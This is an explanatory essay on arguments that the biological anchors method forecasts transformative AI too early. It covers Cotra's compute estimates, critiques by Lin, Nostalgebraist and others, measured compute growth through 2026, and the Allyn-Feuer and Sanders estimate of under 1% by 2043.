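# Arguments that biological anchors forecasts transformative AI too soon

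## How biological anchors turns compute into a date

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described the method in a 2020 draft report. It treats computing power, or compute, as the main constraint on AI. A forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, then estimates the year when somebody could first pay for that much. That year is the forecast for TAI. Cotra's central estimate was around the middle of the century.

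Many readers thought that date too late, while others thought it too early, either because they doubt that compute is what AI lacks or because they expect a long delay between building a capable machine and seeing it change the economy. The objections from this second group apply to particular steps in Cotra's calculation.

### What the forecast is a forecast of

An impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is hard to measure, so Cotra tied it to economic growth. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she set the threshold at growth ten times faster than the prevailing rate. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so TAI would raise growth to about 30%, fast enough to double output in under three years.

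*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) described two kinds of system that could have such an effect. One would take over so many jobs that large parts of the economy could run at machine speed. The other would be an automated scientist or engineer that speeds up research on some other transformative technology more than tenfold. Either would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, and the neural networks of 2020 fell far short of that. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading but was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job involving language.

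### From a brain to a training run

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and its speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though other estimates run higher. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because human engineers probably design less efficient minds than evolution did. A network using that much computation, built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

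These figures describe the cost of running the model. Training it costs far more, and for that Cotra used a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", a second of experience at human speed. H is the horizon length, the amount of subjective time the model must process to get feedback on one training example. The term in brackets is the number of examples, which rises with the number of parameters, P, at a rate Cotra estimated from existing networks.

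She worked through a small case, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. She set the horizon at one hour (3,600 seconds) and chose a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion examples, and training takes roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At an optimistic 2020 price, that would cost $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

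*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, provides a loose check on this. Cotra noted that Anthropic's Fable model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play. She estimated that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is much closer to the network in her 2020 example than to a child's brain.

### Why horizon length matters so much

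For a brain-sized network, horizon length is the one term in the formula that remains very poorly constrained. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

The case for long horizons starts from natural selection, which worked over generations that lasted months or years and probably shaped the human ability to learn quickly. If researchers have to train that same ability into a model, each training example may need to contain months of simulated experience, because it may take that long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

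Several things could shorten the horizon. A model that only predicts the next word gets feedback at every word, and some researchers told Cotra that this kind of learning might use most of the training compute. Human raters can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for its results. It may be possible to split long tasks into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

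Training will probably mix horizons, and the estimate is very sensitive to the mixture. Cotra considered a case in which a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody in 2020 had data to show which share was closer to the truth, so she divided the range into short, medium and long horizons and gave each a probability.

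### The anchors and their weights

Those three cases are the neural network anchors. Cotra added three more, each starting from its own biological quantity, and reserved some probability for all six being too low.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon around 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
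| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon around 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon around 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

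The lifetime figure starts with a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because existing models need far more experience than people do. She then raised it again by ruling out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and discounting values up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, some rich company would probably have trained a transformative model already. For the evolution figure, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁵ FLOP/s, taking a nematode worm as the typical ancestor.

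The weights are judgements, and Cotra said how far she thought a reasonable person could move them. She gave an 80% chance that the compute implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less compute, would be enough, and could see how someone might say one third. She gave 10% to "none of these", and thought 25% defensible but could not see a case for 50%. The calculation of dates treats that 10% as no TAI this century.

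### From compute to a year

All of these requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. The other half of the forecast is how much compute a developer can afford. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide to the framework, describes the approach as appealing because compute is a concrete quantity that can stand in for a much vaguer question about progress.

Cotra projected three trends. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years. The budget for the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles roughly every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Price and budget determine how much computation a developer can buy, and multiplying that by the gain from algorithms gives effective compute.

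The trend in algorithmic progress had the least evidence behind it. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, recounts that Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers. In it, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that no model has yet performed.

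A simplified example shows how a date comes out. The most advanced model of 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose TAI needs 10³⁵, a little above the medium-horizon median. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the method for lay readers, priced a run on this scale at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The gap between 10²³ and 10³⁵ is twelve orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year, which covers about 0.56 of an order of magnitude annually. Twelve divided by 0.56 is about 22, so the lines cross in 2042. (Measured growth since 2020 has been much faster.)

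Cotra's own median is about a decade later than that, largely because she assumed that spending growth would slow. Once budgets double only every two years, her assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, it takes a little over 30 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which points to the early 2050s. After spending reaches its ceiling, it can rise only as fast as the economy, and effective compute grows less than twofold a year.

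The full model runs this calculation over the whole range of requirements. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the resulting chance of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's assumptions with those of forecasters in a 2022 tournament, reports that her best-guess model gave about 46% by 2050 and that she gave 2050 as her own overall median.

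### A bound or a best guess

The curve gives the probability that somebody could afford the training run, not the probability that TAI exists. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, pointed out that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the key task, which may be prohibitively hard. He reported that Cotra expected the method to be too aggressive over the next few years, too conservative more than 50 years out, and most useful in between.

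He nonetheless defended it in a Cold Takes essay for sceptics, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On his reading, the imagined training run is about the crudest route to TAI, and researchers will have had decades to find something cheaper by the time it becomes affordable, so the date works as a soft upper limit. This answers critics who object only that TAI will not be built in the way Cotra describes, but not those who think the crude route would fail however much was spent on it, because then the year it becomes affordable is not an upper limit.

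In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, come to think short-horizon training more promising, and seen faster progress than she expected. She also listed reasons to expect later dates, including regulation and the huge investments required.

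A technical finding that year also pointed towards later dates. Her formula had the number of training examples growing as P^0.8, but the "Chinchilla" study of language models found that it should grow in direct proportion to P. Other things equal, that makes a brain-sized model more expensive to train. A commenter under *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that brains have to learn from little data, so a much smaller network trained on more data might match them.

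Cotra's 2026 forecasts concern nearer milestones. She now works at METR, which measures AI capabilities by how long the same tasks take human experts. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts. Within weeks she judged her predictions about software much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By August, milestones seemed to her to be arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted in January, with mathematics well ahead and planning a wedding still clearly out of reach. She gave no new median for TAI in the post reporting this, and she warned against updating mechanically, because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, and such tasks suit AI unusually well.

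Other critics attacked the method and expected transformative AI earlier than biological anchors implies. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and thought researchers would find a quite different approach first.

Critics who expect a later date can dispute four parts of the forecast. First, TAI may need more compute than most of the anchors imply. Cotra put 80% of her probability on the long-horizon anchor and those requiring less compute, and lowering that to one third would push the median back by decades. Second, effective compute may grow more slowly than she projected if chips stop getting cheaper or investors lose patience. Third, compute may not be sufficient, so a developer could pay for the training run and get a model that still cannot do the work. Fourth, Cotra defined TAI by its effect on economic growth, which could come later than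 the date her model estimates, when somebody can first afford to train the system.

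## Doubts that more compute is enough

The biological anchors forecast assumes that a large enough training run would produce transformative AI. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) quote the claim behind Cotra's model. She thought it likely that researchers could produce a transformative model within a few years of trying, using the architectures and algorithms of 2020, some amount of computation between the lifetime and evolution anchors, and as much training data as they wanted. She wrote that her model would not be useful to anyone who gave this a small probability.

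Jennifer Lin disputed the claim that more compute is enough in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022). She doubted that the architectures of 2022, the designs that set how a network's units connect and update, would become generally intelligent at any size. She also doubted that rerunning evolution could support the forecast, because nobody knows how to set up the search.

### Whether existing architectures scale

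One argument for scaling, which Cotra's report mentions, is that a large enough neural network can represent practically any continuous function (the universal approximation theorem). Lin replied that even if a network can represent the solution, training may never find it. Her example was the feedforward network, a simple type in which signals pass once from input to output. Such a network could easily represent the procedure for adding long numbers, but training on short sums does not teach it to add longer ones.

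Drawing on recent theory, she argued that training a feedforward network is roughly equivalent to fitting a linear model with a free choice of features. This is a big improvement on older methods, in which people designed the features by hand. But it is still a kind of regression and leaves no room for a working memory.

The theory does not cover the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and its successors. When a reader objected that other architectures behave very differently, Lin agreed that she had not shown they would fail. She had offered the result as an example of how someone might show this. Her first premise is therefore a reason for doubt. She could imagine TAI coming from a paradigm more efficient than deep learning, after a breakthrough that takes much longer than 30 years.

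The importance of this doubt depends on how likely it is that the brain has some "special sauce" outside the space of current algorithms, which nobody has measured. A commenter under *A review of the Bio Anchors report* attributed the disagreement to intuition, saying that Lin found this about 50% likely and Cotra about 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% generous. Lin accepted the description and said that this one uncertainty might dominate the debate about dates.

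If Cotra raised her probability for "none of these" from 10% to 50% and reduced the anchors' weights in proportion, her chance of TAI by 2052 would fall from 50% to about 28%, and her chance by 2100 from almost 80% to a little over 40%. The forecast's median would then no longer fall within this century.

### Whether evolution sets an upper limit

The evolution anchor is based on the neural activity that went into evolving human brains, which Cotra estimated at 10⁴¹ FLOP. Natural selection produced those brains without any insight, so researchers who ran out of ideas could in principle repeat the process. Lin pointed out that, besides neurons, they would need an environment as complex as the Earth, a set of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies through which each brain can sense and act.

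Lin did not expect the environment to be a technical obstacle, but thought simulating it might use up much of the available compute. Nobody knows how much detail the evolution of intelligence requires. Ahuja and Schmidt made estimates for two environments suggested by Nuño Sempere, another critic of the anchor. Running the hardware for the game *Minecraft* through a billion years of evolution would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and simulating the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are trivial next to 10⁴¹. A blogger who proposed simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom arrived at 10⁶⁰.

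Ege Erdil tried to avoid the problem by starting from the Earth's energy budget. He estimated how much computation physics would allow with that energy, reduced the figure to account for inefficiency, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced his theoretical efficiency with that of real brains and bodies and got between 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. These estimates are upper bounds on how much information processing could have happened on Earth. They are not upper bounds on the computation needed to rerun evolution, because a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used.

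Only a planet where evolution produced intelligence has anybody to make this estimate, so Earth's history may have been unusually lucky. Erdil thought allowing for this could raise the compute requirement by up to six orders of magnitude, but he also saw a case for no adjustment if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last 10 million years.

The search itself is the harder problem. Researchers must first decide which features of a brain may vary. If the permitted range leaves out the design that works, no amount of computation will find it, and if the range is too wide, the search may never reach it. Lin thought that evolution had searched a much larger space than the algorithms of 2020 cover, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Brains combine feedforward and feedback signals, follow more complicated rules from one moment to the next, and rewire themselves during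 life. Researchers have no definition of this space, so they can't even estimate how much compute a brute-force search through it would take.

If she is right, 10⁴¹ FLOP is not an upper limit, which undermines Karnofsky's defence, on Cold Takes, of the forecast as a bound. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reached nearly the opposite view of the anchor. He considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, which brings the forecast forward. His argument is sound if researchers already have a method that works, because that method will almost certainly be more efficient than natural selection, but it does not help if they have none.

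A better reply to Lin is that researchers do not have to define the space in advance, because they can try designs, keep what works and change direction. Carl Shulman, commenting on an earlier debate about biological anchors, argued that the best algorithms for a given level of compute tend to follow soon after the compute arrives. New paradigms would then be a result of cheap computation rather than a separate obstacle. His account fits the history of deep learning fairly well, though that history does not include the particular discovery that Lin thinks may be necessary.

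### Running out of examples

Cotra's claim also assumed an unlimited supply of training data. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinchilla study of language models suggests training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. At that ratio, Cotra's brain-sized network, with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, needs 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 20 times the entire stock of text. Training it would take about 10³¹ FLOP, which matches her short-horizon anchor. So even the lowest of her three neural network anchors requires far more text than exists. John Crox, in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), expected data to become a serious constraint at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 30,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

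For longer tasks, feedback is the scarce resource. The medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, is enough for about 100 billion years of experience. That is roughly 90 trillion nine-hour tasks, each of which needs a result the model can learn from. Cotra's formula includes the computation for those tasks but not the work of inventing them and judging the results.

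According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, models like GPT-4 consume dozens of terabytes of text, many orders of magnitude more than a toddler needs to learn to speak. It attributes the difference to the genome, which gives animals neural circuits that already do complex things. Cotra allowed for some of this when she raised the lifetime anchor about a thousandfold, but more computation makes up for inefficient learning only if there are more examples to process.

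Developers have eased the shortage by getting models to produce their own examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. If a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests, the supply of useful attempts is practically unlimited. *Takeoff speeds update* covers o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models, which relied on this kind of training. Crox thought such training might speed up progress considerably but did not know how general the gains would be.

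Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that data, like compute and investment, can probably keep growing on trend until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown.

The need for trillions of long examples also looks doubtful now. In July 2024, METR found that leading models could do tasks at about the level of a good researcher working for half an hour. By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, they were close to doing tasks that take a person a day. No developer had collected anything like 90 trillion long tasks, so skills learned from text and short, checkable problems must carry over considerably to longer work. The data objection remains strongest where results come slowly and are hard to judge, as in running a company or choosing a research programme.

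### Moore's law as the hidden assumption

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computation gets cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford any finite amount of it, even enough to simulate all animal evolution, so the anchors contribute little to the forecast.

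His own variations on the model partly support this. The model gives roughly a 78% chance of TAI this century if computation becomes several million times cheaper, 52% if it becomes about 860 times cheaper, and 34% if hardware prices don't improve. Cheaper chips therefore account for more than half of the 78%. The probability rises fairly steadily as computation gets cheaper because Cotra spread her estimates of the compute required over some 20 orders of magnitude, so each extra order of magnitude of compute adds about six percentage points.

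The rising cost of chip factories is a reason to doubt that the hardware trend can last. A commenter under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* noted that this cost doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020, when world output was around $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2080, and chip progress would have to slow long before that.

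Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in 2026 that continued hardware progress was only one of many background assumptions, like assuming that no meteor hits the Earth first. The comparison is too generous to Cotra, because many engineers expected chip progress to falter by mid-century, while very few expected a meteor. He argued more convincingly that AI has advanced so quickly that it now seems likely to reach general intelligence before Moore's law ends, in which case chip prices in the distant future matter very little.

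Alexander conceded a related point that Nostalgebraist had made almost in passing, that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little research. That forecast turned out to be the number that mattered most.

### How fast effective compute grew

In his retrospective, Alexander compares the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements, using figures that Crox assembled. The physical compute forecast below is Cotra's total divided by her figure for algorithms.

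| Yearly growth | Cotra's forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

Physical compute alone grew as fast as Cotra had expected from physical compute and algorithmic progress combined. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she didn't account for developers running each training job for longer. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the total error.

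The error arose because Cotra lowered the gain of about 1.7-fold a year implied by the image-classifier study, and because the study itself was a poor guide. Researchers had already found most of the easy ways to reduce compute on its 2012 benchmark, but had more left to find on newer and harder tasks.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought even the threefold figure underestimated how quickly the cost of reaching an existing capability falls. He also thought that estimates from benchmark prices, which ranged from 16-fold to 26-fold a year, were too high.

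These corrections undermine one argument for later dates, that effective compute would grow more slowly than Cotra assumed. They also show that the choice of anchor contributed little to her error. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

Crox put the measured growth into a related model by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI on AI research and had predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Alexander summarises the result as 2030, but *Takeoff speeds update* shows that growth alone brings the date forward only to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 depends on Crox's estimate that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He extrapolated from there to 100% and cut the effective compute required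 from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². This assumes that automation rises fairly smoothly as effective compute grows, which someone who shares Lin's doubts would reject.

The same problem affects the simpler calculation. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020, it will have grown by twelve orders of magnitude by about 2032, but the idea that TAI requires twelve is an assumption. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed to match results that an earlier model has already achieved. Effective compute would have grown just as fast if Lin were right, and because no model has yet been transformative, the measurements cannot show how much effective compute TAI needs, or whether any amount is enough.

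The trend also has to hold for several more years. At the measured rate, the largest training run of 2032 would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP of physical compute. That is past the point where Crox expected energy to become a constraint and not far below his limit for data. Hobbhahn criticised Cotra for entering growth rates as single fixed values, which made her model overconfident. Her rates turned out too low, but extending 10.7-fold growth into the 2030s without a range repeats the same mistake.

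### How general the models of 2026 are

Whether Lin was right about architectures depends on what the models can do, and in mathematics they have done more than almost anyone expected in 2022. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Models have since contributed to research papers.

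All this came from deep learning. Alexander found no paradigm change between 2020 and early 2026, and the largest departure from the earlier trend was letting models reason at length before they answer, which began in 2024. It is hard to argue that such networks cannot do original abstract reasoning. But computers can check a model's work more easily in mathematics than in any other field, so the shortage of examples matters least there.

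METR's measurements of task length are broader evidence, though they mostly cover software. Alexander thinks they rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, since models have long been able to do tasks lasting seconds without being transformative. But this confuses how long a person would need for a task that the model completes, which METR measures, with how long the model takes to get feedback in training, which is Cotra's horizon. A model trained mostly on short feedback can finish long tasks, and this makes the anchors that require less compute more plausible.

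*Takeoff speeds update* describes METR's tests of November 2024, in which leading models did about as well as human researchers when both had roughly four hours for a research engineering task, but people gained much more from additional time. Models have since managed longer tasks, though unevenly. In August 2026, Cotra still considered planning a wedding clearly beyond them.

Models that can contribute to research in mathematics still cannot plan a wedding, so abilities do not all improve together as effective compute grows. More training may fix this weakness, as it has fixed others. Until it does, results in mathematics are poor evidence that the same models can do most other jobs.

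In the most aggressive of Crox's scenarios, AI would do most of the research behind some papers in mathematics and computer science, and would be able to automate every task in the economy by the end of 2026. Such papers have appeared, but models are still nowhere near able to do all the work that people do.

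## The estimate of less than 1% by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work. Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, had advised chip makers and won a top prize in a technology forecasting tournament.

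They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour, and that exists on a large enough scale to do it. A superhuman system that costs thousands of dollars an hour would not qualify, and neither would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. Sanders said they would have given higher probabilities to AI as smart as people, or to AI that doubled world output. The 0.4% is therefore not their probability for TAI, which has a less demanding definition.

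Sanders raised the same issue about another forecast, which used compute to predict when world output or energy use would jump by 30%. He thought it left out the chance that training an AGI would cause such a jump, since the first AGI would probably be very expensive.

### The ten steps

The paper divides the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded. It then multiplies these probabilities to estimate the chance that all ten steps succeed.

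| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
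| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The last five rows give the chance of avoiding a delay past 2043, which is higher than the chance of avoiding the event that could cause it. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a severe war a 40% chance by 2042 but put the chance of war derailing AGI at 30%. A delay of a few years would often be enough to push transformative AGI past 2043, because they expected it to come near the end of the period if it came by then. The delay caused by AI is an odd case, in which a superintelligent but expensive AGI advises people to slow down.

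Much of the pessimism comes from the deadline. The paper gives a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders guessed 3% for 2053 "without much thought". Ten more years would give time to build chip factories, make algorithms more efficient and recover from setbacks.

### Learning from the real world

People learn a job by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. This takes years because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. An AGI that learned the same way might not finish before 2043, so the second step requires a training method that avoids most of the waiting for results.

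DeepMind's AlphaZero could teach itself Go and chess quickly because a computer can simulate the board and calculate who has won. Driving is harder to speed up. Simulations of traffic are imperfect and mistakes on real roads can cause collisions, so companies send out fleets of cars and pay people to supervise them. When a reader objected that training a driving network takes less time than a teenager's lessons, Sanders replied that the slow part is the cycle of deploying a system, gathering data, retraining it and redeploying it.

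Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who criticised the paper at length, thought the step was hardly an obstacle. People learn most physical skills within ten years, and the forecast covers twenty. Developers can also run tens of thousands of copies at once. Based on existing methods, he thought a system might need about 10,000 rounds of learning one after another, or a little over a year at an hour per round.

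Sanders agreed with most of this but still expected interaction with the real world to be a bottleneck. He pointed out that companies very rarely appoint a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever the candidate. He also found it hard to imagine thousands of copies of an AI learning to be swimming instructors by practising on children.

These examples show that some jobs may be slow to learn, but they do not justify 40% as a general figure. Sanders accepted that if AGI existed in 2023, learning time would not be a barrier, whereas an AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn everything. The probability of the second step therefore depends heavily on when the first one succeeds. It also depends on what AI learns first. Christiano argued that a system running ten times faster than a person could gain 20 years of research experience in two, then help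 solve the problem of physical skills.

### What an hour of work would cost

The third step has the lowest probability, and it depends on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started with a conventional estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, then added three orders of magnitude for the complexity of individual neurons and two for how often neurons compute, which gave 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

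In 2023 an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, performed about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $2.50 an hour to rent. Matching the brain would take between 100,000 and a million of them, at $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To reach $25 an hour, the cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" uses the higher figure and expects better hardware to cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. The remaining factor of at least 1,000 has to come from software that does the same work with much less computation than a brain. The paper estimates that an early AGI might need anything from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and only the low end of that range would be cheap enough.

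On Cotra's assumptions, by contrast, running costs were already low enough in 2023. Her transformative model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and so needs ten H100s, which together cost $25 an hour.

The two forecasts are closer on training compute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted Cotra's lifetime anchor but thought her neural network anchors were too high. A brain running at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s performs 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP in a billion seconds, which is between her lifetime median of 10²⁸ and her short-horizon anchor's 10³¹. They disagree with her mainly about the brain's computation, the cost of running an AGI, and the factories and power stations needed to run it everywhere.

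Christiano considered the brain estimate the least convincing part of the paper. The estimate relied partly on how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single biological neuron, but imitating a neuron closely may take far more computation than doing the neuron's useful work. He noted that, by these figures, replicating the human visual cortex should take millions of times more compute than anyone had used, yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tasks.

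Sanders replied that they did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely. He was willing to lower the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, partly because it might also take many synapses to imitate one artificial neuron. The change would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the third step. Raising that step from 16% to 36% increases the final probability only to 0.9%, so this concession alone would still leave it below 1%.

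Current models suggest a much larger correction. Cotra's estimate for a frontier model, about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, implies 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. That is 4% of one H100's capacity and 250 times less than the bottom of the range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered. Such models can already do long software tasks, and for this kind of work 10²⁰ FLOP/s is about 2.5 million times too high. That figure could still be right for abilities that models lack, but there is no particular reason to think those need so much more computation.

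In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall 100,000-fold in about four and a half years.

The trend cannot simply replace the paper's calculation, though, because the cost of achieving a benchmark score can fall only after some model has reached that score. No model can yet do nearly all human work, so there is no starting price from which to extrapolate. A benchmark question also comes with everything needed to answer it, whereas an hour at work may include finding out what the problem is, using several tools and correcting earlier mistakes. Developers can also spend the savings on longer reasoning, so the price of a finished job may not fall even when the price per token does. Even so, the 16% now looks far too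 low for work done on a computer.

### Cars and robots

Self-driving cars were the main test case in the argument between Christiano and Sanders. Christiano supposed that driving uses about a tenth of the brain. Driving would then need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s even if software were a thousand times more efficient than the paper's brain estimate, but he thought existing self-driving cars used closer to 10¹⁴. Someone who believed the paper's figures should therefore be amazed that such cars worked at all, and could learn little from their poor performance.

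Sanders called this an excellent argument but resisted the conclusion. He guessed that driving takes 1% of the brain and that the requirement could fall anywhere between 10¹⁴ and 10²³ FLOP/s, so he found the result surprising but not shocking. That range is so wide that almost no result from self-driving could have counted against his view. He added that the cars still needed far more practice than a teenager and coped badly with unfamiliar roads, heavy snow or a firefighter waving traffic around a burning car. He thought handling such situations might require several orders of magnitude more computation.

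Christiano also criticized how the paper uses the slow progress of self-driving cars. Weak algorithms, too little compute, or slow learning from real traffic would each explain that slow progress. Counting it as evidence for all three obstacles makes AGI look harder than the evidence justifies.

Sanders's caution about self-driving cars had proved justified. About five years before the exchange, he had predicted that robotaxis would arrive long before individuals could buy self-driving cars, and that they would spread one city at a time. Christiano had made a bet in 2017 with a median forecast of 10 to 20 US cities having robotaxis open to the public by mid-2023. The actual number was zero or one.

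Sanders also said in advance how the progress of robotaxis by 2030 would affect his view. If they were widely used across the United States but rare elsewhere, his view would stay the same. If they still struggled with crowded parking lots, he would think AGI was further off. If they could quickly learn the signs and rules of new countries, he would expect AGI much sooner.

At the time, Sanders was regularly riding in robotaxis in San Francisco run by Cruise, a General Motors company. Cruise suspended its service that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding, city by city. This is close to what Sanders expected, but it is weak evidence about AGI, because permits, maps and the cost of vehicles also limit how fast a robotaxi company can grow.

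Sanders's best evidence about robots in general concerned their hardware rather than their intelligence. Many people would operate a robot remotely for very low wages, yet companies rarely hire anyone to do it. If existing robots were good enough for most physical jobs, remote operators would already be using them. Human bodies, by contrast, repair themselves, last for decades and use little energy.

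The test shows that an AI with human-level skills would also need better robots, but it doesn't rule out Christiano's reply that a more capable AI could manage with worse ones. Another reader suggested that an AGI could hire people for physical work. Sanders replied that this wouldn't meet his definition, because it would be silly to say that AI had automated all work if everyone except the chief executive still had to go to work.

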